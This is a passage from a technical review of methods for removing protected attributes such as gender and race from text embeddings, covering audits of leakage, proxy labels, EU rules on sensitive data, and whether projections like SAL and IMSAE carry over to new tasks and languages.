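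|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

INLP lost 15 to 19 points of accuracy, probably because it trains a new classifier each round and deletes the directions that classifier uses. With few examples, the later classifiers pick up chance patterns, and deleting their directions also removes any sentiment information those directions contain. SAL deletes only two directions, which limits how much sentiment information it can remove.

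Two of the published figures need caution. With an even mix of dialects, removing one direction with SAL appears to raise the gap from 0.14 to 0.41. At the other three mixes, removing one direction never raised the gap by more than 0.01 and left it at or below 0.34, so 0.41 may be 0.14 with its digits swapped. For the 80% mix with two directions removed, the paper reports a gap of 0.17 but also a fall of 0.27 from 0.40, which would leave 0.13.

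Auditing a removal method takes just as many labels even if the removal needed few. Detecting a two-point leak with the best of ten probes takes about 7,300 labelled test texts, which is more than SAL used for removal. The probes also need training data.

### Removal without paired labels

Sometimes a deployer knows what share of people belong to each group but not who belongs to which. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, adapted SAL to this situation. Their method, AMSAL, begins with a random assignment of attribute values to texts and then alternates between two steps:

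1. Treat the current assignment as correct, and find the directions in which the vectors vary most with the attribute, as SAL does.
2. Reassign the attribute values so that they match the vectors as well as possible along those directions, while keeping each group close to its known share.

The method runs from several random starts, keeps the assignment with the strongest covariance, and removes the directions associated with it. It assumes that a wrong assignment would rarely produce a strong covariance by chance.

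AMSAL can remove the wrong attribute if its only information about the groups is that they are equal in size. For example, it can split the four points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) by the first coordinate, with a strength of 2, or by the second, with a strength of 1. Both assignments are stable, and AMSAL keeps the stronger one. It therefore removes the first coordinate, even if that coordinate is sentiment and the second is race.

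In a test on real tweets, with sentiment and race both evenly split, AMSAL's assignment and two alternatives matched race for only 55% to 59% of the tweets but matched sentiment for 74% to 76%. Removal based on AMSAL's assignment lowered sentiment accuracy from 0.77 to 0.52 and widened the true positive rate (TPR) gap from 0.14 to 0.17. When true labels for 20% of the tweets were used to choose between assignments, accuracy was still only 0.57 and the gap grew to 0.29.

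Shao and colleagues report that the problem eased when 80% of the tweets had one sentiment, but the evidence is weak. AMSAL's score on a measure that weights both sentiments equally still fell from 0.66 to 0.49, close to the 0.44 it would get by always giving the same answer.

On biographies, AMSAL assigned the right gender to 85% of the BERT vectors but only about 55% of the FastText vectors. With FastText, it narrowed the TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.17, while SAL with the true labels narrowed it to 0.12. With BERT, the gap was 0.18 whether SAL used the true labels or AMSAL's guesses, so that test doesn't show whether the wrong guesses mattered.

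The researchers recommend comparing AMSAL's assignment with the main-task labels, which the deployer has. A close match is a warning that removal will damage the main task. They also advise against using the method without checking its accuracy on a proper sample, since automated removal can create a "false sense of security". The audit therefore still needs real protected-attribute labels, even though AMSAL reduces the need for them during removal.

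### Errors in proxy labels

Many datasets use a proxy for the attribute, such as pronouns for gender or neighbourhood and wording for race. If the proxy is wrong at random, it makes leakage look smaller. Suppose the groups are equal in size, 20% of the labels are wrong and a probe identifies the true attribute with 70% accuracy. Measured against the proxy, its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%,

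so a leakage of 20 points looks like 12. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured leakage shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. The covariance that SAL relies on shrinks by the same factor. SAL can still find the right direction, but it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision, or 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong.

Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't reduce them. Race labels in the tweet collections are based on dialect, so a Black author who writes standard English is mislabeled during both removal and testing. The audit can then pass without checking whether that author's race still leaks.

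Two proxies can agree and still both be wrong. Shao and colleagues guessed gender from a list of gendered words, and their guesses matched the labels in the biographies more than 96% of the time. But those labels came from a similar list, so both could contain the same mistakes.

A deployer who has to use proxies for removal should still try to collect self-reported labels for the final test, though this can be expensive. Shao and colleagues used one Twitter collection that took age and gender from a survey, and after filtering it contained just over 3,000 tweets by 817 people. If those people were evenly split between two groups, a test with one independent answer per person would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

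### EU rules on sensitive data for bias testing

Asking people for their race also requires a legal basis. In the EU, the new Article 4a of the AI Act provides one for bias testing. The amendments that added it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so the permission is available well before the main duties for high-risk systems begin.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems must meet all of the Act's safeguards in addition to strict necessity. One is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not achieve the purpose effectively. The Act also sets conditions on re-using the data.

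Strict necessity was disputed during the negotiations. National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final agreement as reinstating strict necessity.

Separate proposals would change the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. In July, they still had to pass through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Member states settled their own position only on 21 October, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A deployer therefore shouldn't plan around the proposals yet.

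Strict necessity gives the deployer a reason to work out the sample size before collecting any data. A hospital that wants to detect a two-point leak can justify asking for several thousand labels, but it would struggle to justify labelling every patient. Guessing race from the text instead of asking for it is unlikely to avoid the rules, because the guess is still information about a person's race.

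## Checking that removal carries over to another task

An audit covers one set of vectors and one main task. A recruiting firm that has tested its profession classifier may then want to use the same cleaned vectors to predict which applicants will get an interview. Shao and colleagues ask practitioners to consider how universal a removal method is. Even with the same method, encoder and language, results can differ greatly between tasks.

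### What can change between tasks

Some methods work well when a task has two possible answers but poorly when it has many. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained an encoder to mix texts from different groups while separating texts with different answers. They compared this method with seven other systems on biographies from two, four, six and eight professions. It had one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness with two professions, but the worst with eight.

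The mix of groups and answers can also change, which matters most to a deployer who reuses an old projection. In the earlier example, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. The first coordinate is gender, and the second is profession plus a random error. Suppose the firm applies the SAL projection fitted on that data at a second employer, where half of each gender are surgeons. Without removal, a classifier there could ignore gender and recognise 97.7% of the surgeons in each group. The old projection leaves a score equal to the second coordinate minus 0.6 times the first.

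| Person at the second employer | Average score without removal | Average score with the old projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1.6 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1.6 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −0.4 |

A classifier retrained on these scores correctly identifies 79% of the male surgeons and almost all of the female ones. The projection has created a TPR gap of 21 points, and accuracy falls to 89%. The scores can also be used to predict gender, since guessing "man" whenever the score is below 1 is right 69% of the time. Refitting SAL on the second employer's data would remove only the gender coordinate and avoid all three problems.

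A better projection could not remove this risk in general. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee equal rates of positive decisions for every classifier on every population.

Changing the encoder can affect both how much accuracy is lost and how much bias is reduced. In their multilingual study, Shao and colleagues used SAL to remove gender from English biographies. Profession accuracy fell by 0.1 points with multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, but by 2.1 points with Llama 3.1 and 2.7 with Mistral 7B. The TPR gap narrowed by 1.9, 0.7 and 1.3 points respectively, so the two newer models lost more accuracy for a smaller improvement. Akbari and colleagues found the opposite with Obliviator, where newer models lost less accuracy, so a deployer can't assume that upgrading the encoder will reduce the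 loss.

The right fairness measure also depends on the task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compares coreference resolution with hate speech detection. In coreference resolution, a system works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the main harm is a missed link, such as failing to connect "she" with "the farmer". In hate speech detection, a missed post leaves abuse online, and a false alarm censors someone who did nothing wrong. The TPR gap measures only the missed posts, so a deployer who moves from coreference resolution to hate speech detection also needs to compare false alarms between groups.

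### Predicting helpful posts on Stack Exchange

The largest losses from SAL in this literature are on data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Shao and colleagues collected posts in English, Russian and Portuguese, and trained classifiers to predict whether a post was helpful (at least four upvotes) or unhelpful (none). The protected attribute was the author's reputation, with the top 1% of authors in one group and the bottom 98% in the other.

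They then fitted SAL separately in each language. The table gives the results with multilingual BERT. Its last column uses the earlier comparison with coin flips, on the assumption that helpful and unhelpful posts are equally common.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Gap from coin flips at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 78.3% | 58.7% | 16.2 points | 1.4 points | 5.0 points |
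| Russian | 70.0% | 58.1% | 18.0 points | 2.9 points | 7.3 points |
| English | 67.5% | 63.2% | 10.7 points | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |

The gap nearly closed in all three languages, but in Portuguese and Russian the resulting classifier was not much more accurate than guessing. On the English biographies, the same method and encoder had lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

Much of the difference arises because upvotes decide which posts count as helpful and are also a major source of authors' reputation. The features of a text that suggest a reputable author, such as a clear explanation, are therefore often the ones that make a post helpful, and SAL can't remove these shared features without also removing evidence of helpfulness. Gender and profession are also linked in the biographies, but gender isn't calculated from profession.

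Shao and colleagues left out posts with one to three upvotes and authors between the two reputation groups, which probably strengthens the link because only clear cases remain. A classifier on a real forum would also have to handle the posts in between.

English lost much less accuracy partly because its classifier had less to lose. But removal took away a quarter of the English classifier's accuracy above 50%, compared with more than two-thirds in Portuguese, so something else must differ. Entanglement doesn't explain the gap, since upvotes work the same way in all three languages. One possible reason is the amount of training data, which was 4,058 posts in English and 1,670 in Portuguese.

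Larger models didn't solve the problem. In Portuguese, SAL lowered accuracy by 18.2 points with both Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. With Mistral, it narrowed the gap from 20.9 to 11.4 points. Replacing some of the original classifier's answers with coin flips would have narrowed it further, to about 8.8 points, for the same loss of accuracy.

A forum should also check whether upvotes fairly measure helpfulness. If readers upvote well-known authors regardless of what they write, the labels will be biased towards those authors, and some predictions counted as errors after removal may be more accurate than the labels. The forum could test this by asking experts to rate a sample of posts without seeing who wrote them.

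### When removal can improve accuracy

Whether removal can help depends on how the new task's training data differs from the cases the system will later meet. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, distinguish three ways in which a protected attribute can become a misleading clue:

- **Presentation:** the same condition looks different in different groups.
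- **Prevalence:** the condition is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** people label the groups by different standards.

Reputable authors write more of the helpful posts on Stack Exchange, so the data has a difference in prevalence. If readers also favour famous names when rating posts, the data has a difference in annotation too.

Jones and colleagues proved that removal can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data follow the same distribution. They call removal effective if it takes out something an ordinary classifier would have used, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for the test.

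1. An ideal classifier uses features related to the attribute only if they help predict the label in the training data. Removal can therefore be effective only if they do help there.
2. Removal is harmless only if those features don't help on the test data.
3. If the two sets of data follow the same distribution, the features help in both or in neither.

The proof assumes unlimited training data, so it doesn't rule out small gains like the one SAL produced with FastText. It also concerns only accuracy, and a deployer may reasonably accept lower accuracy to get fairer decisions. But anyone who expects removal to improve accuracy on a new task should be able to say what will differ between training and use.

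Jones and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that hide the attribute during training, using 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. When they added no bias to the data, hiding the attribute never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then damaged the training data for one group by corrupting images, dropping cases or changing labels, and tested on undamaged data. Hiding the attribute helped the disadvantaged group only when they had corrupted the images and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It helped little when they had dropped cases or changed labels.

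When the attribute was hard to predict, hiding it lowered accuracy substantially for both groups. Weak signs of the attribute may be more tightly mixed with signs of the disease, so that removing one damages the other. The experiments used images and adversarial methods, so the result may not carry over to SAL and text. A deployer still has reason to run a probe on the original vectors for each new task before fitting a removal. If the probe barely beats guessing, there is little to remove, and removing it may lower accuracy substantially.

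### Bias in representations and bias in decisions

A deployer could skip these tests if bias measured once, in the representation, reliably predicted bias in every task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether it does across hundreds of trained models. They measured bias in word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close male and female words are to other lists of words, such as those for careers and family. They made the vectors less biased in some runs and more biased in others, then trained systems on them for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

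WEAT did not reliably predict bias in decisions. The two rose and fell together in only a few settings, most clearly for coreference with one of the two types of word vector. Elsewhere there was usually no correlation, and sometimes a negative one. Even with unmodified vectors, switching from one type to the other could reverse the bias. In English hate speech detection, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women with one type of vector, and 4 points lower with the other.

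The experiment didn't test projections such as SAL. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that delete a gender direction because earlier work had found that words still cluster by gender afterwards. They expected such methods to improve WEAT scores without changing decisions.

Later studies found that the correlation between representation bias and bias in decisions depends partly on whether both are measured with the same words or data. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tests of the decisions. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure of representation bias that had correlated strongly with bias in decisions. When the study applied that measure to a dataset other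 than the task's own, the correlation vanished, and representation bias explained only 2.5% of the variation in decisions. But *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that the two kinds of measure didn't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between them.

Those studies mostly measured general associations in a model. Shen and colleagues measured leakage from the vectors each classifier used, where a closer connection seems likely. They ran eight systems five times each on two tasks. The table shows five of them.

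| System | Probe accuracy for race, tweets | TPR gap, tweets | Probe accuracy for gender, biographies | TPR gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.9% | 38.8 points | 98.0% | 14.9 points |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 points | 97.6% | 11.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 points | 88.6% | 9.4 points |
| Encoder that mixes the groups | 54.2% | 11.9 points | 76.3% | 15.7 points |
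| Classifier that receives the attribute | 100% | 9.9 points | 100% | 9.6 points |

The last system explicitly uses each person's race or gender and trains on examples balanced to keep it from learning misleading links. A probe can recover the attribute perfectly from its vectors, yet its decisions were among the fairest on both tasks. The encoder that mixes the groups hid the attribute best. It also greatly reduced the gap on the tweets, but on the biographies the gap was slightly wider than with no removal.

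Across the systems, the correlation between hiding the attribute and making fair decisions was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. Shen and colleagues calculated these figures from thousands of simulated results for each of five groups of methods. The simulation adds no new evidence, so the exact values are uncertain. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because one system with complete leakage and a small gap is enough to show that decisions can be fair even when the representation reveals the attribute.

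Recent models show a similar separation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight language models Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. In one test, each model divided 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. In another, it scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed.

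Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with high status. The association was strongest in Gemini 3.6 Flash, which gave elite surnames 62 more points than common surnames for high-status backgrounds, but its decisions barely changed with the surname. For five models, the surname's effect on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. The correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to show whether a link exists.

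The decision test also showed that Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates with any surname about 3 to 6 points lower than the same candidates with no name, which a test of associations would have missed. The study tested the models through prompts and didn't examine their internal vectors, so it supports testing decisions but provides little evidence about projections.

### Side effects on other groups

A deployer who removes gender bias usually checks the result for men and women, but the same change can make the system less fair by religion, age or disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four ways of reducing bias in ten language models. Two of them delete a direction from the vectors inside the model, in one layer or in the last five. Each attempt targeted bias by gender, race, religion or profession, and the study then measured bias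 in all four categories.

The bias score was how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. The methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias but frequently increased another one or made the model less coherent. The evidence is weakest for religion, because only 78 of the 2,123 test examples concern it. This gives the religion score a standard error of almost six percentage points, so small changes in it could be due to chance.

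Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found side effects after training three models to avoid gender bias. They trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than removing anything from the vectors. Their test questions cover nine attributes. Half give enough information to answer, and for the rest the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

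Overall accuracy improved for most attributes. But on questions that don't give enough information to answer, all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance, and the researchers also report losses for sexual orientation and disability. An average over all the questions would have hidden these losses. In older machine-learning research that Paraschou and colleagues summarise, improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for another in 57.5% of cases on average.

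These results give a firm good reason to check other attributes. As with several probes, testing many attributes calls for a stricter threshold.

### A check for each new task

1. Write down what the new label means, who or what produced it, and whether the protected attribute influenced it. If one quantity feeds both, as upvotes do, expect a large loss.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the original vectors. Record each group's true positive rate, and its false alarm rate if false alarms cause harm. If the purpose is fairness and the groups already fare equally well, there is nothing for removal to repair.
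3. Refit the removal on texts from the new task. If the firm wants to reuse the old projection, it should test both versions.
4. Retrain the main-task classifier on each version of the cleaned vectors.
5. Measure both groups again on texts that played no part in fitting, and compare the gap with the one that coin flips would give. Repeat the measurement for other attributes that could matter.
6. Compare the results with a tolerance set for this task.

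If other people will receive the vectors, the firm also needs to repeat the leakage audit.

Suppose a company allows a loss of three points and wants to cut the TPR gap by two-thirds. It uses SAL with multilingual BERT on English text for two tasks.

| Task | Accuracy loss | Cut in the TPR gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.1 points | 12% | Fails on the gap |
| Helpful posts | 4.3 points | 88% | Fails on accuracy |

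Neither task passes. For professions, the method removes too little bias, so the company could try one that removes more. For helpful posts, it loses too much accuracy, and the company should first look for a better label. Changing the encoder wouldn't be enough, because the smallest accuracy loss that Shao and colleagues found with SAL fitted in the same language was 3.7 points, with Mistral 7B in English.

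Each attribute needs its own check, even within one task. In English hate speech detection with multilingual BERT, removing race narrowed the gap from 4.1 to 2.8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7. Removing gender left accuracy unchanged but widened the gap from 4.4 to 5.1 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

After deployment, some changes call for the whole check again and others for only part of it.

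| Change | Steps to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New label, or a new way of producing it | All | The label may depend more on the attribute |
| New encoder, layer or averaging method | 2 to 6 | The old projection no longer fits the vectors |
| Different mix of groups or answers | 2 to 6 | The direction to remove may have moved |
| Classes added, merged or split | 2 to 6 | Some methods work worse with more classes |
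| New type of classifier | 2, 4, 5 and 6 | It may use information that the old one couldn't |
| New decision threshold or fairness measure | 5 and 6 | The vectors are the same, but the errors that count may differ |

For routine retraining on more texts from the same population, the firm needs to run only steps 5 and 6. It should still compare each group's share of its applicants, and the share of each answer within each group, with the figures from the last full check. A gradual shift in either can make an old projection harmful even if nobody has changed the system.

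## Checking that removal carries over to another language

Shao, Ziser and Cohen tested SAL only on English. They warned that it might behave differently in languages with rich morphology, where words change form to mark gender, number or case, because removal could destroy information that the system needs. A recruiting firm that expands from Britain to Germany and France therefore can't assume a projection that passed its English tests will work on German and French biographies.

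### Grammatical gender

Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine even when they refer to things, a property known as grammatical gender. A noun's gender can vary between languages. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "spoon", which is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. The grammatical gender of a noun for a person usually matches that person's gender, so in Spanish a male doctor is a "doctor" and a female doctor is a "doctora".

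Russian marks gender on past-tense verbs as well as pronouns. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) gives the example of "on govoril" ("he spoke") and "ona govorila" ("she spoke"). Deleting the pronouns from a Russian biography would therefore leave clues to the person's gender in the verbs.

These endings also carry information unrelated to bias. In the Spanish phrase "el libro de la médica, premiado en 2020", the masculine "premiado" shows that the doctor's book won a prize, whereas "premiada" would mean that the doctor won it. A projection that deletes the difference between masculine and feminine endings could leave a system unable to tell whether the book or the doctor won.

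Languages mark gender in different parts of the text, so the directions that encode it differ too. An English encoder learns gender mainly from pronouns, names and words such as "husband". A German or French encoder also learns it from articles, adjectives and job titles. Earlier work summarised in Shao and colleagues' multilingual study found that the gender directions of different languages overlap only partly.

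Suppose the average vector for men is (1, 0) in English and (0.6, 0.8) in French, and the average for women in each language is the negative of the average for men. A projection fitted on English sets the first coordinate to zero. English men and women then have the same average, but the French averages are (0, 0.8) for men and (0, −0.8) for women, so 80% of the difference between them remains.

### Profession prediction in German and French

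Zhao and colleagues extended Bias in Bios with biographies in French, Spanish and German. Shao and colleagues used the English, German and French biographies to test whether SAL transfers to another language. The table shows the TPR gap, in points, with vectors from Llama 3.1.

| Biographies | No removal | SAL fitted on English | SAL fitted on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
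| German | 26.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 |
| French | 25.0 | 25.1 | 19.3 |

The projection fitted on English did not narrow the gap in German or French, while fitting a projection on each language itself narrowed the gap by more than five points. Accuracy would not have revealed the failure, because it stayed within 0.3 points of its original level in both languages with either projection.

The contrast is strongest in Llama 3.1, however. In the other seven models in the study, the effect of fitting SAL on German ranged from narrowing the German gap by 1.1 points to widening it by 0.1, so fitting in the right language often achieved little. Fitting on French helped more reliably, narrowing the French gap by more than three points in five of the eight models. With multilingual BERT, the projection fitted on English narrowed the German gap from 27.6 to 23.1 points, while the one fitted on German narrowed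 it only to 27.3.

The warning about lost information didn't hold here. When SAL was fitted on the same language, German and French lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy in any model, while English, which has the simplest morphology of the three, lost up to three points. But predicting a profession seldom depends on which noun an adjective agrees with. A system that extracts facts, such as who won a prize, could still lose accuracy.

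Neither German nor French passes with Llama 3.1 under the limits used for the two English tasks, which were a loss of at most three points and a two-thirds cut in the gap. The best projection cut the gap by 19% in German and 23% in French.

### Removing several languages in turn

Shao and colleagues propose a multilingual version of SAL, iterative multilingual spectral attribute erasure (IMSAE). It removes directions for one group of languages after another:

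1. Choose a sequence of language groups. The main experiments begin with all the languages together and continue with individual ones. The fullest version uses every combination, which makes seven groups for three languages and 31 for five.
2. Start with a projection P that changes nothing.
3. For the first group, add up the products of vector and attribute over all its texts and apply P, which gives Ω = P Σ xᵢzᵢᵀ.
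4. Decompose Ω as in SAL, drop the strongest directions and keep the rest, U. Update the projection to UUᵀP.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next group. Because P has already deleted the earlier directions, each round finds only what is left.

A simpler approach pools the texts of all languages and runs SAL once. For an attribute coded as a single number, such as +1 and −1, the pooled data has only one covariance direction, so one run can't remove two different ones. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of English and French texts, the pooled direction lies halfway between the English and French directions. After removal, English men are at (0.2, −0.4) and French men at (−0.2, 0.4). The remaining differences cancel out in the pooled data, so running SAL again would remove nothing, but each language still has 45% of its original difference.

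Pooling also gives more weight to the language with the most texts. The training data contains 295,044 English biographies and 49,373 French ones, a ratio of about six to one. The table shows how that ratio would affect the example.

| Projection fitted on | Difference left in English | Difference left in French |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0% | 80% |
| Both, equal numbers of texts | 45% | 45% |
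| Both, six English texts for each French one | 12% | 72% |
| Both, using IMSAE | 0% | 0% |

The same cancellation can make an audit misleading. After pooled removal with equal numbers of English and French texts, a linear probe trained on the pooled vectors would detect no gender information, although a separate probe for each language would detect it easily.

Shao and colleagues argue that using many combinations of languages also makes the projection more robust for a language missing from the data. The extra combinations shouldn't help much if the attribute is coded as one number. The covariance of any group is the sum of the covariances of its languages, so once each language's direction has been removed, the combinations have nothing left to remove. Three languages need at most three directions. This may also explain why the researchers got similar results whether they began with all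 the languages together or with individual ones. A missing language benefits only to the extent that the other languages' directions cover its own.

The profession results are consistent with that. With Llama 3.1, IMSAE fitted on all three languages left a gap of 22.2 points in German and 21.3 in French, slightly worse than SAL fitted on each language alone. When IMSAE was fitted without the language being tested, the gaps were 27.2 and 24.5, hardly any improvement. Pooling gave similar gaps of 27.1 and 24.6.

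Shao and colleagues write that IMSAE reduced bias more than single-language SAL, on average, in two of their three main models. Their figures support this only for multilingual BERT. In 16 comparisons, covering all eight models in German and French, IMSAE left the smaller gap in seven, SAL fitted on the language being tested left the smaller gap in seven, and they tied in two. For a firm with enough labelled biographies in each language, IMSAE's main advantage is that it needs one projection instead of several.

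### Hate speech in five languages

The study also tested IMSAE on tweets in English, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese. The main task was to detect hate speech, and the protected attributes were the author's gender, race, age and country. The table shows some of the TPR gaps, in points, for multilingual BERT.

| Language and attribute | No removal | SAL fitted on the same language | IMSAE, all five languages | Test tweets |
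|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, age | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 8,746 |
| English, race | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 8,646 |
| Polish, gender | 11.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1,446 |
| Polish, race | 6.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1,235 |
| Spanish, race | 10.2 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 410 |
| Portuguese, gender | 12.0 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 163 |
| Portuguese, race | 1.0 | 1.1 | 12.3 | 163 |

IMSAE did best in English and Polish, the languages with the most data. In Spanish, it did little to reduce the race gap (the paper's text reports a fall of 6.2 points for Spanish, but that is the Polish figure). In Portuguese, the race gap rose from 1.0 to 12.3 points while accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.6%, so a deployer who checked only accuracy would have thought the system had improved.

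The Portuguese figures are very uncertain, though. The rise in accuracy amounts to two tweets out of 163, of which 86 come from one racial group and 77 from the other. Even if half the tweets were hateful, about 40 per group, and the classifier recognised 60% of those, the standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/40), or 11 points. Both the original gap of 1.0 and the later one of 12.3 could be due to chance, and so could the apparent improvements in Portuguese. Reducing the standard error to three points would take about 530 hateful tweets from each group.

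Gaps of exactly zero need a different check, because a classifier that gives every tweet the same answer has no TPR gap. This almost certainly happened with the Polish tweets grouped by country, where one of the two groups had only three of the 471 test tweets. All eight models had a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 99.6%, both before removal and after every method. A classifier that always gave the same answer would produce exactly these figures if it got two tweets wrong. Shao and colleagues left this case out of their main results because the groups were so unequal.

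The evidence is less clear for the Polish race gap. Accuracy was between 90% and 91.5% in all eight models whatever the method. A classifier that never flagged a tweet would score about the same if 9% of the tweets were hateful, but the study's dataset tables don't give the share of hateful tweets. The zero gap also didn't carry over to other models. In the worst case, the gap rose from 16.3 to 35.7 points after IMSAE was applied.

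The English race result is unlikely to come from a classifier that mostly gives one answer. That classifier was right 84.8% of the time, while a classifier built on another model scored only 75.8% on the same tweets after IMSAE. If a single answer were right for 84.8% of the tweets, the second classifier would have done much worse than always giving that answer. A deployer can check by counting how often the classifier gives each answer in each group.

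Results were erratic when the language being tested was left out of the fitting data. For age bias in English, IMSAE fitted on the other four languages reduced the gap with multilingual BERT from 9.1 to 0.1 points, while SAL fitted on any one of those languages changed it by at most 0.3 points. With the other seven models, IMSAE fitted on the same four languages left gaps of 0.2 to 10.1 points.

In the equivalent test on the Stack Exchange posts, removal appeared to carry over to English and Portuguese but not to Russian, where the gap with multilingual BERT was 18.0 points before removal and 17.9 after. The English and Portuguese results, including the loss of accuracy, almost exactly match those of SAL fitted on the language itself. This would happen if the data used to fit the projection had always included English and Portuguese, so only the Russian result is clear evidence about transfer.

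### Studies that compare pairs of sentences

Other researchers report more successful transfer, but they measured bias differently. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of English sentence pairs based on American stereotypes. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. The bias score is the difference between the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence and the ideal of 50%.

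"Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models: Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing Techniques" tested five methods on multilingual BERT in English, French, German and Dutch, fitting each method in one language and testing it in all four. SentenceDebias worked best, reducing bias by 13% on average. It collects sentences containing words such as "he", swaps those words to make a second version of each sentence, finds the main direction in which the model's representations of the two versions differ, and subtracts that direction from the representations. When fitted on English, it lowered the bias score from 9.3 to 6.6 points in German and from 17.7 to 15.1 in Dutch.

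Bias scores in English got worse with all five methods. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to overcompensation, where a method pushes a nearly unbiased model past 50% in the other direction. They also found that fitting a method on a different language from the one tested often worked best.

Small samples may explain part of both findings. The study tested each type of bias on three sets of 40 pairs. With only 40 pairs, the share in which an unbiased model prefers the stereotyped sentence would differ from 50% by an average of 6.3 points through chance alone. If the researchers measured each set's distance from 50% before averaging, as seems likely, the starting score of 6.1 for English is about what chance alone would produce, and removal could hardly have lowered it.

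Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, used the same test sentences but removed bias in a space shared across languages. They trained an autoencoder on the vectors that the language model Aya Expanse computed for 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each in all four languages. One encoder compresses every vector to 128 numbers. A separate decoder for each language uses those numbers to rebuild the vector of the original sentence or of its translation. Sentences with the same meaning therefore end up close together, and a direction found in English should match those in other languages better.

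The table shows bias scores after removal fitted on English.

| Test language | No removal | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

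In the original space, the English projection did little for the other languages, just as SAL fitted on English did little for German and French biographies. In the shared space, both methods improved the score in all four languages. Several scores are close to the 6.3 points expected by chance, which leaves little room for further improvement on this test. But a model that chose between sentences at random would also score about 6.3. Compressing each vector to 128 numbers could damage the model's ability to process language, so a deployer would have to test for that before treating the lower scores as a reduction in bias.

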